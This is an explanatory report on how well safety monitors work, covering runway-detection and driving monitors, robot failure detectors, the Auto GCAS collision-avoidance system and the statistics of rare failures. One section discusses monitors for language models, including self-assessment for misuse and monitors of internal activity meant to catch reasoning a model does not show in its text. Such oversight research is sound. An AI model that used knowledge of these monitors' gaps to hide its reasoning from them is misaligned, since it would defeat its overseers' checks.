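|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Position and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Image and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
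| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong (roughly 215 of 447) and almost 690 that it got right. Their separate gains add up to 0.127 and their combined gain is 0.097, so about a quarter of the sum is overlap. Dario and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that the monitors complement each other because the combined gain nearly matches the sum.

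The comparison with random rejection is less encouraging. On these ordinary images, the position and image monitors did little better than chance. The internal monitor did almost twice as well as chance, with less than half the Availability Cost of either other monitor. With all three monitors, the network was wrong on almost 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without monitors.

This may underrate the position monitor, which is meant to reject images taken outside the operating domain, where the network is not guaranteed to work. The study counts such a rejection as lost availability whenever the network's output is correct. But an aviation authority might not want the aircraft to use the output there at all, in which case the rejection loses no useful availability.

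The researchers also corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. They left out the position monitor, because the corruption did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The results varied widely:

| Corruption | Hazard without monitors | Image monitor: gain | Image monitor: cost | Internal monitor: gain | Internal monitor: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
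| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The image monitor removed all the hazard from medium defocus blur and severe noise, but only by rejecting every image. That is sensible under severe noise, where the network fails on four out of five images. Under mild noise, the monitor also rejected almost every image, although the network would have been right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues accept such losses because these corruptions are rare in practice. The loss under fog is easier to justify because the system's operating domain excludes fog.

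Frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, is more worrying. At medium severity it almost doubled the network's error rate, but the image monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. That monitor measures four properties of an image, so it can miss a change that hardly affects them. Adding the internal monitor still left a Residual Hazard of 0.275, higher than the hazard of the unmonitored network on clean images.

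The internal monitor performed worst when the network did. Under severe noise, it rejected 6% of the network's errors and 46% of its correct outputs, so random rejection would have been safer. This is probably because the monitor examines only the boxes that the network draws, and has nothing to check if noise prevents the network from detecting the runway at all. This is a failure of independence, like sharing a power supply or sensor, except that the shared part is the neural network itself.

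Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems. They scored each image separately, but a real landing approach produces a long series of images. Whether a missed error matters depends on how many more follow it and what the pilot or autopilot does in the meantime.

### Rules and language-model judges in a driving monitor

Besides safety and availability, Ferreira and colleagues require a monitor to fit within the system's limits on time and computing power. Yu and colleagues tested this requirement on Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then plans its path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model makes ten plans a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 0.1 seconds for each.

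The monitors compare the path with the model's explanation. If the explanation is "change lane left" but the path stays in its lane, something has gone wrong. The researchers labelled 150 pairs of paths and explanations by hand and set aside 50 with unreliable explanations, which usually described something that was not in the scene. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path did not match the explanation. A monitor in a real car would have to recognise unreliable explanations without human help, so the results below describe favourable conditions.

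The simplest monitor uses rules. It translates the explanation into standard actions with a dictionary of 200 phrases, translates the path into the same actions using limits on speed, acceleration and curvature, and raises an alarm if the two lists disagree. The other monitors use an AI model, called a judge, to score how well the explanation matches the path from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm at 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues tried four judges. Three are language models that reason in text before they answer. The fourth, Jev 1.14, reads text but returns only a probability for each possible score.

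The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of mismatches that the monitor finds). The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, and missed five of the 26 mismatches. Its precision was 0.84, its recall 0.81 and its F1 score 0.82.

A mismatch is not always dangerous, so the researchers also recorded which paths were unsafe. There were nine among the 100. If each unsafe path counts as one unit of hazard, and every alarm leads to a safe response, their counts translate into the three measures as follows:

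| Monitor | F1 for mismatches | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.18 | not measured |

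The rules are fast enough to check every plan almost fifty times over, but their 22 alarms found only two of the nine unsafe paths, about as many as 22 random alarms would have found. Every judge found seven. The two paths that all the judges missed matched the explanations given for them, so even a perfect check for mismatches between path and explanation would not have flagged them. Nine cases are too few to rank the judges by Safety Gain, but the difference in false alarms is clearer, with Jev raising more than twice as many as Opus.

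The language models timed in the study are far too slow to check every plan. A car at 15 m/s travels 56 metres in the 3.75 seconds that DeepSeek typically took. Qwen took 30 seconds to judge a plan that covers 6.4 seconds, so its verdict would arrive long after the manoeuvre ended. Jev came close to the limit, with a median of 0.102 seconds, but 5% of its answers took longer than 0.156 seconds. These times also exclude preparing the evidence for the judge. No monitor in the study was shown to be both accurate and fast enough to check every plan. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may not be necessary, since successive plans overlap, but they leave open how often a monitor would have to check.

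Giving the judges better evidence helped more than using a better judge. The judges in the table received the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map. Without this, all four scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and the small Qwen model with lane positions outperformed Opus without them. In one case, the explanation said to nudge left around a bin, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, and Opus flagged a mismatch. But the lane itself curved right, and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as planned.

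The poor result for rules doesn't count against rules in general, because this monitor had to interpret free text with a phrase list, while the factory robot's supervisor only compares distances. But a more direct rule also performed poorly on the road. It raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths but also raised 33 false alarms.

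An engineer can trade missed demands against false alarms by changing the judge's threshold. When only a score of 1 triggered an alarm, between 77% and 88% of the alarms were correct, but the judges found at most 42% of the mismatches. When any score up to 4 triggered an alarm, the judges found at least 88% of the mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false. Yu and colleagues recommend the strict setting if an alarm makes the car abandon its manoeuvre and the lenient one if it only saves the plan for later review. Requiring two alarms in a row had a similar effect to a stricter threshold. With Qwen as the judge, it raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

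### Monitors for language models

Researchers know the right answer for a runway, but they often don't when a monitor watches conversations with a language model. Anthropic has used a monitor called self-assessment since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and the model that wrote the response assesses whether the conversation is potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

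The 78% is a rate of agreement with another AI model, not a Safety Gain. Harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower the figure, and one that only the monitor catches could count as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. When harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags false. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would yield 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. This is tolerable when a flag only queues a conversation for review, but it would be a serious loss of availability if each flag ended the conversation.

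Other monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic wants them because, as models improve, more of their reasoning happens without appearing in the text they write, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss it (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate this activity into ordinary language. One module turns the activity into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

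Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute says that many AI monitoring techniques are new and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

To calculate a Safety Gain for a monitor of internal activity, engineers would need cases in which they know what the model was concealing. Researchers can create some by deliberately training a model to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a model in a test where AI agents had to find out what was wrong with it, and agents that could read a translation of its internal activity did better than those that could not. But the agents were investigating, whereas a supervisor has to recognise the problem in time to intervene, without raising too many false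 alarms about models that behave normally.

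## Testing whether acting on alarms improves the outcome

A monitor can predict failures accurately and still be useless. Suppose the factory adds a monitor that raises an alarm when it predicts that the robot will drop the part it is carrying. If the alarm comes after the part has fallen, the prediction is right but stopping the robot achieves nothing. Stopping can also ruin a job that would have succeeded, if the alarm comes just as the robot is about to put the part down correctly.

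When an alarm stops the robot, nobody sees how the run would have ended without it, so ordinary test data cannot show whether the alarm was worth acting on. Safety Gain and Availability Cost compare averages with and without a monitor, but they don't show which alarms came too late or whether a different response would have worked better.

### Replaying the same moment twice

In a simulator, engineers can go back to the moment of the alarm and try both choices. This is called a counterfactual test:

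1. Run the simulation normally and save its complete state at regular intervals.
2. Restore a saved state and let the robot carry on.
3. Restore the same state again and apply the intervention.
4. Repeat both several times with small random disturbances, and compare how often the task succeeds and what it costs.

The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For the factory robot, that includes positions and speeds, the planner's memory, the supervisor's latch, any messages in transit and the random numbers used to simulate sensor noise. If the latch were missing, a stopped robot might start moving when the state was restored, and the test would compare two different situations.

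Engineers can check that a replay is accurate by restoring a state and changing nothing. The replay must then reproduce the original run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made this check 3,000 times in *RESCUE*, and the robot arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. However, a stricter test without random disturbances showed that, in tasks with simulated sensor noise, the robot's controller did not receive the same observations in the replay as in the original run. The researchers corrected this and repeated the affected replays. The check should therefore cover the controller's inputs as well as the robot's movements.

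### When a failing run can still be saved

The study used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models attempted simulated handling tasks in 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, all by running out of time at step 220. The researchers ran 128,340 replays from states saved every eight or ten steps.

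The researchers compared letting the model continue with running a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it was gripping, then draws back and settles before the model takes over again. Each replay had only the time left in the original run. They called a moment recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least one half, so a moment with four replays needed at least three successes. They ran up to 16 replays where the result was close.

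| Model and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable by the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 14 of the 66 failures had at least one moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. With the routine also available, the number rose to 34. Carrying on can succeed where the original run failed because each replay contains slightly different disturbances, so some of the original failures were partly bad luck. When the researchers removed the disturbances, carrying on never succeeded, but the routine still worked in 31 of the 61 failures they could replay this way.

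In the last two rows, the routine did worse than leaving the robot alone, so a response that helps one robot may hinder another. Whether a run can be saved therefore depends on the response as well as the robot's situation. It also depends on the deadline. In a side experiment with π0.5, giving each replay a fresh time limit instead of the time remaining changed whether 29 of 55 failures were judged savable.

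Among the 14 failures in the first row that carrying on could have saved, the last recoverable moment typically came early, at step 44 of 220. Every monitor in the study raised its alarm too late, after the last recoverable moment, in more than half of the cases where the two times could be compared. A monitor's timing has to be judged against that of random alarms, which would have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures in the OpenVLA-OFT groups.

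### The break-even false-alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the robot and start the task again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived the highest false-alarm rate at which this is worth doing. They count costs in resets, so one reset costs 1. The example below uses illustrative values:

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | *p* | 0.10 |
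| Share of failures that the monitor detects | *d* | 0.8 |
| Cost of one step | *c* | 0.005 |
| Step at which a failed run ends | *T* | 220 |
| Step at which the monitor detects a failure | *t* | 100 |
| Length of a successful run | *L* | 120 |
| Step at which a false alarm occurs | *a* | 100 |

Let *C* be the average cost of completing a task without a monitor. A successful run costs *cL*. A failed run costs *cT*, plus a reset, plus the cost of starting again, which is *C*. Therefore

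*C* = (1 − *p*)*cL* + *p*(*cT* + 1 + *C*)

and solving for *C* gives

*C* = *cL* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 + *cT*)

In the example, *C* is 0.6 + (0.10 / 0.90) × 2.1, or about 0.83 resets.

A correct alarm saves only the remaining steps of the failed run, *c*(*T* − *t*), which come to 0.6 resets, because the run would have needed a reset anyway. A false alarm turns a run that would have succeeded into a reset and a new attempt. This adds 1 + *C*, less the steps the interrupted run no longer takes, *c*(*L* − *a*). In the example, the net addition is 1 + 0.83 − 0.10, or 1.73 resets.

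At the break-even rate *f*, the savings from correct alarms equal the losses from false ones:

*p* × *d* × *c*(*T* − *t*) = (1 − *p*) × *f* × [1 + *C* − *c*(*L* − *a*)]

so

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T* − *t*) / [1 + *C* − *c*(*L* − *a*)]

In 1,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor detects 80 of them, which saves 80 × 0.6 = 48 resets. Each false alarm offsets 1.73 of those resets, so about 28 false alarms cancel the saving. Over the 900 successful runs, that is a break-even false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. Setting the monitor's threshold for a 5% rate, which might seem strict, would therefore make the robot less productive.

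The highest acceptable false-alarm rate depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If 30% of runs failed and nothing else changed, that limit would be 8.6%. A monitor that provides a net benefit with a poor controller may therefore stop doing so when the factory installs a better one.

### Good predictions that didn't pay

On the altered tasks, even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Real monitors detect failures later and miss some. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while. With OpenVLA-OFT it detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133, which lowered the break-even rate to 1.01%. The researchers had set its threshold for 5% false alarms, but the rate on new data was 7.25%. Using the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed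 task.

The researchers judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set by five standard measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts. To pass, a monitor had to do clearly better than a reference level, after allowing for variation between tasks. When the researchers instead tested whether acting on the alarms was better overall than never intervening, the monitors passed in none of the 15 combinations. The 75 verdicts overlap because the measures are related and the test sets share data, so the contrast is descriptive, not a statistical test.

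One reason for the gap is that all the failed runs lasted 220 steps, while most of the successful ones were much shorter. Counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers considered only the early part of each run. A monitor can therefore score well on whole runs just by tracking their length, which doesn't help to stop a run early.

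The factory should compare a monitor with having no monitor, because beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor helps. Five of the 15 combinations cost less than random alarms raised equally often, but so did a deliberately inverted version of the progress monitor, on all four of its test sets.

The researchers then tried two changes to make the monitors useful. Sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the added cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still gave no clear benefit on the altered tasks. They also chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the resulting threshold never triggered an alarm on new data, so minimising cost meant not using the monitor.

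Monitors like these can still be worth using. On the deliberately weakened models, a monitor that reads the neural network's internal activity had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six evaluations, and the largest reduction came where 34% of runs failed. The results are also limited to simulations of two models, with assumed costs and only one recovery routine. But the progress monitor still did worse than never intervening with OpenVLA-OFT when the researchers valued the time of a typical successful run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

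### Adding harm to the calculation

This study measures only what it takes to complete a task. A failed run wastes time but never breaks anything or hurts anyone. Safety supervisors exist because some failures do cause damage or injury, and preventing a rare but serious harm can justify far more false alarms than saving time can.

To include harm, let *h* be the average harm caused by a failed run that nobody stops, measured in resets. If one such run in 1,000 would injure someone, and the factory would accept 10,000 resets to prevent one injury, *h* is 10. Assume for now that every correct alarm comes in time to prevent the harm. Each correct alarm then saves *c*(*T* − *t*) + *h*. The cost of completing a task without a monitor also rises, because some attempts now end in harm:

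*C* = *cL* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 + *cT* + *h*)

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d*[*c*(*T* − *t*) + *h*] / [1 + *C* − *c*(*L* − *a*)]

With the other values unchanged, *C* is 1.94 and the break-even rate rises from 3.1% to 33%. If only a quarter of the alarms came before the injury, only a quarter of *h* would count as saved, and the break-even rate would fall to 9.7%. If a sudden stop can hurt someone, the expected harm from stopping increases the loss from every false alarm and reduces the saving from every correct one.

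The break-even rate never exceeds the detection rate, 80% in this example, however large *h* becomes. A monitor that stopped 80% of failing runs and 80% of successful ones would be no better than stopping 80% of runs at random. The factory would have to repeat the interrupted tasks, and each new attempt would carry the same risk as the last.

Many people will be reluctant to put a value on an injury, but they can instead calculate how much harm would justify the false alarms they already have. For the progress monitor with OpenVLA-OFT, it would take an average of about 0.6 resets' worth of harm per failed run, provided that the alarms come in time. A 1% chance of damage equivalent to 60 resets would be enough. The study's conclusion against that monitor is therefore sound for a robot that can only waste time, but could easily be reversed for one that can break things.

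### A supervisor that pilots leave switched on

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the design rules for Auto GCAS, the supervisor that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The developers ranked the system's purpose last, although by the reasoning above, a supervisor that prevents deaths should be acceptable even if it raises many false alarms.

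A calculation that only weighed crashes against needless pull-ups would reverse the last two. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would otherwise end in a crash into the ground, the system prevents 98% of these crashes, and a crash is a million times as bad as a needless pull-up. The system would then be worth having even with nine needless pull-ups on every flight. But the calculation assumes that the system is always on, and no pilot would leave it on. If it were off half the time, it would prevent only 49% of crashes, far fewer than a system that prevents 90% and stays on.

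The developers had seen this happen with earlier systems that only warned the pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of these systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

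Auto GCAS achieves this by waiting. Lyons and colleagues describe a "nuisance budget", the period in which the system has to act. It starts when pilots would no longer consider a recovery needless and ends when the strongest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, compares this path with a digital terrain map, and takes control when little time remains. In effect, it calculates the last recoverable moment during the flight, which the robot researchers could find only by replaying a run afterwards. This is possible because the recovery is always the same manoeuvre and engineers can model an aircraft's flight accurately. Predicting whether a robot can still pick up a dropped block is much harder.

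Waiting until the last moment leaves little room for error, so the flight tests approached it gradually. Skoog describes crews rehearsing every run in a simulator before aiming an F-16 at a mountain. In the first runs, a pilot would still have had at least four seconds to react. Later runs reduced this to three seconds, then two, and finally 1.5, unless the crew reached their comfort limit first. The developers measured the margin in seconds because a height that is safe in a shallow dive may be fatal in a steep one.

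An earlier research programme on automatic ground collision avoidance made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 pilots, and in 1995 the system saved the test aircraft from a crash. Later tests added 103 flights and more than 1,600 recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). On the last flight, the crew flew low over desert and mountains to see whether the system would intervene needlessly, and imitated typical F-16 accidents to see whether it would intervene when it should. A Lockheed engineer on board saw dirt being kicked up from the desert floor but saw no needless activations.

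### What the recorded saves show

The system entered service in late 2014. It has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, or 11 aircraft and 12 pilots according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older than the other.

Each save is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, because a real flight can't be replayed. For the unconscious student pilot, the figures that Hobbs and colleagues give allow a rough estimate. The aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so it would probably have hit the ground if the recovery had begun just over three seconds later. Lockheed Martin reports that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so it isn't certain that he would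 have crashed. But he would have had to wake up, understand the situation and respond within about three seconds. An engineer could refine this estimate by simulating the recorded dive with the recovery delayed by one, two or three seconds.

Because the system acts so late, most genuine saves should be as convincing as this one. A supervisor that intervened 30 seconds before a predicted crash could be credited with many more saves, but in most of them the pilot would have had plenty of time to pull up. Saves by the factory robot's supervisor are hard to count for the same reason, since many of the people it stops for would have stepped back anyway.

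A list of saves, however convincing, does not measure effectiveness, because it omits the crashes that still happen with the system. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The collisions that remain with the system are those it was never designed to prevent, those it tried but failed to prevent, and those it caused. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system and ten crash with it (two outside its design, seven it failed to prevent and one it caused), the ratio is 0.10. Neither Lockheed Martin nor AFRL gives the number of crashes despite the system, or of needless recoveries in service, alongside its count of saves.

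Pilots may also fly differently because they have the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much could fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. If a pilot dives lower because of the system and it then prevents a crash, that counts as a save, even though the pilot is no safer than without the system. Comparing crash rates per flight hour before and after installation would include this effect, but other changes over the same years, such as better training, would also affect the rates.

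## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures

Suppose the factory wants to claim that its supervisor misses at most one demand in a thousand. It can run trials with a dummy, but a supervisor that good will probably handle the first few hundred without a miss, and one several times worse may too. The factory needs to know how many consecutive trials without a miss would justify the claim.

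### Counting demands without a failure

If the supervisor misses each demand with probability *p*, it handles *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, it handles 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean trials show very little. Testers usually continue until a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

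For one in a thousand, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 demands after rounding up. The last column assumes that each trial takes two minutes:

| Claimed limit on missed demands | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence | Time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 hours |

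Ladkin (2015) gives a rule of thumb in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* for how many failure-free trials a claim needs. Divide 3 by the claimed limit on the failure rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 for 99%. A limit of one in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in a thousand or worse, a run that long would be failure-free at most about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the supervisor meets the claim, which also depends on what engineers knew about it before the trials.

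By the same arithmetic, testing alone cannot support the most demanding claims. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner at about one in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, and 95% confidence would take three times as long. The paper also gives a US fatal accident rate for cars of a little over ten per billion miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive almost 300 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

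If the factory had planned from the start to tolerate one miss, it would have needed about 4,740 demands instead of 2,995 for 95% confidence in the one-in-a-thousand limit. But a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, so the factory would want to repair it, and the repaired program needs a new count. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each fault fixed. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more failures only from the second. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives cases in which, under some cautious assumptions about what engineers believed before testing, even an endless run of successes after a failure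 would not restore the required confidence.

### Conditions that the count depends on

The formula assumes that every demand has the same chance of failure and that no demand affects the next. These assumptions can fail if the supervisor retains data between demands. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output. The program could pass 65,535 trials and fail the next one. Ladkin considers protection functions better suited to these statistics than most software, because they often return to a fixed initial state after each demand. The factory robot's supervisor returns to its initial state when an operator presses reset, provided that no counter or buffer keeps its old value.

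Testers must also decide what counts as one demand. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) defines a demand on a reactor's protection system as the whole course of events from leaving safe operation to shutdown, not one cycle of the software. Similarly, a dummy that stands near the factory robot for ten seconds produces 200 scanner readings but only one demand.

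Even separate approaches may not be independent. Suppose the scanner fails only on humid days, and the factory runs 100 trials on each of 30 dry days. For this fault, the factory has 30 observations, not 3,000, and they support only the claim that the scanner fails on fewer than about one day in ten. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Including doubt about independence in their calculation gives a more cautious bound.

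The trials must also resemble real use. If the dummy always approaches from the front, and 2% of real demands involve somebody stepping out from behind a pillar, the supervisor could miss all of those. It would then fail on one demand in 50 after passing a test for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Small differences matter too. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A service record from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

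The count applies only to one version of the software on one kind of hardware. Daniels and Tudor would restart it after any change, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Unchanged software can also fail when its surroundings change. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failing, and fails on 29 February 2020. The testers also have to notice every failure. If they record only whether the robot touched the dummy, they will count a stop that came 0.2 seconds late as a success.

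Daniels and Tudor conclude from such cases that many models of software reliability do not give trustworthy results, and note that the aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software failure rates. The electronics standard IEC 61508 does include such a method. Supporters of the statistics agree that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. The counter and the leap day are good reasons to check the conditions, but they don't show that the conditions never hold. For a small supervisor that resets after every demand, engineers can check most of the conditions by reading the code. For a whole operating system, Ladkin himself considers this nearly infeasible.

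The calculation is useful even when its conditions may not hold, because it shows the minimum evidence a claim could need. If a company's test miles would not support its claim even with every condition met, they will not support it in practice. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommended the calculation for this reason.

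### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the robot's planner is also meant to stop for people, so that somebody is hurt only if the planner and the supervisor both fail. Because direct testing is so slow, a developer might test each one separately. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Under that assumption, two sets of 2,995 trials could replace three million.

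But some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% are hard, perhaps because the person is crouching in poor light. The planner and the supervisor each fail independently on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each therefore fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one demand in 1,000, as before. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

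The reason is that a failure of the planner reveals something about the demand. The planner fails only on hard demands, and on those the supervisor fails one time in ten, not one time in 1,000. This happens even if the two share no hardware or sensors. In general, the joint failure rate is

*p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB)

where *p*A and *p*B are the two overall failure rates, and θA and θB are the chances that each side fails on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. Here it is 0.000099, against a product of 0.000001, so almost all of the joint failure rate comes from the term that multiplication leaves out.

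The example also assumes that the two sides fail independently on hard demands. If both failed on the same tenth of hard demands, the joint rate would be one in 1,000 and the supervisor would add no protection. If they failed on different tenths, the joint rate would be zero. Each side's own failure rate is the same in all three cases, so no amount of testing the sides separately can distinguish these cases.

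This problem has also appeared in experiments. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson in which people working independently wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. A second program can still help a great deal. A later analysis of the same data estimated that a majority vote among three programs would be five to nine times as reliable as one program.

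### A simple channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired channel can also shut the reactor down, and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

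Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a dangerous failure, however long it was in use. For the complex channel A, they use the probability *p*A that it fails on a random demand. For the simple channel B, they replace the failure rate with *p*B, the probability that it is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
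2. If B is perfect, that cannot happen.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
4. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is *p*A × *p*B.

Multiplication is valid in the last step because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. A hard demand can make an imperfect supervisor more likely to fail, but step 3 already allows for the worst that an imperfect supervisor could do. Zhao and colleagues picture two urns, one containing all the demands that A might face and the other containing all the programs that B's developers might have written. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

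If the planner fails on one demand in 1,000 and the supervisor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. This is the average of a 99% chance that the supervisor is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the supervisor is imperfect and the pair fails on up to one demand in 1,000. In the example with hard demands, the supervisor is known to fail, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is one in 1,000. The true rate of one in 10,000 is below this bound, which is calculated as if an imperfect supervisor caught none of the planner's failures.

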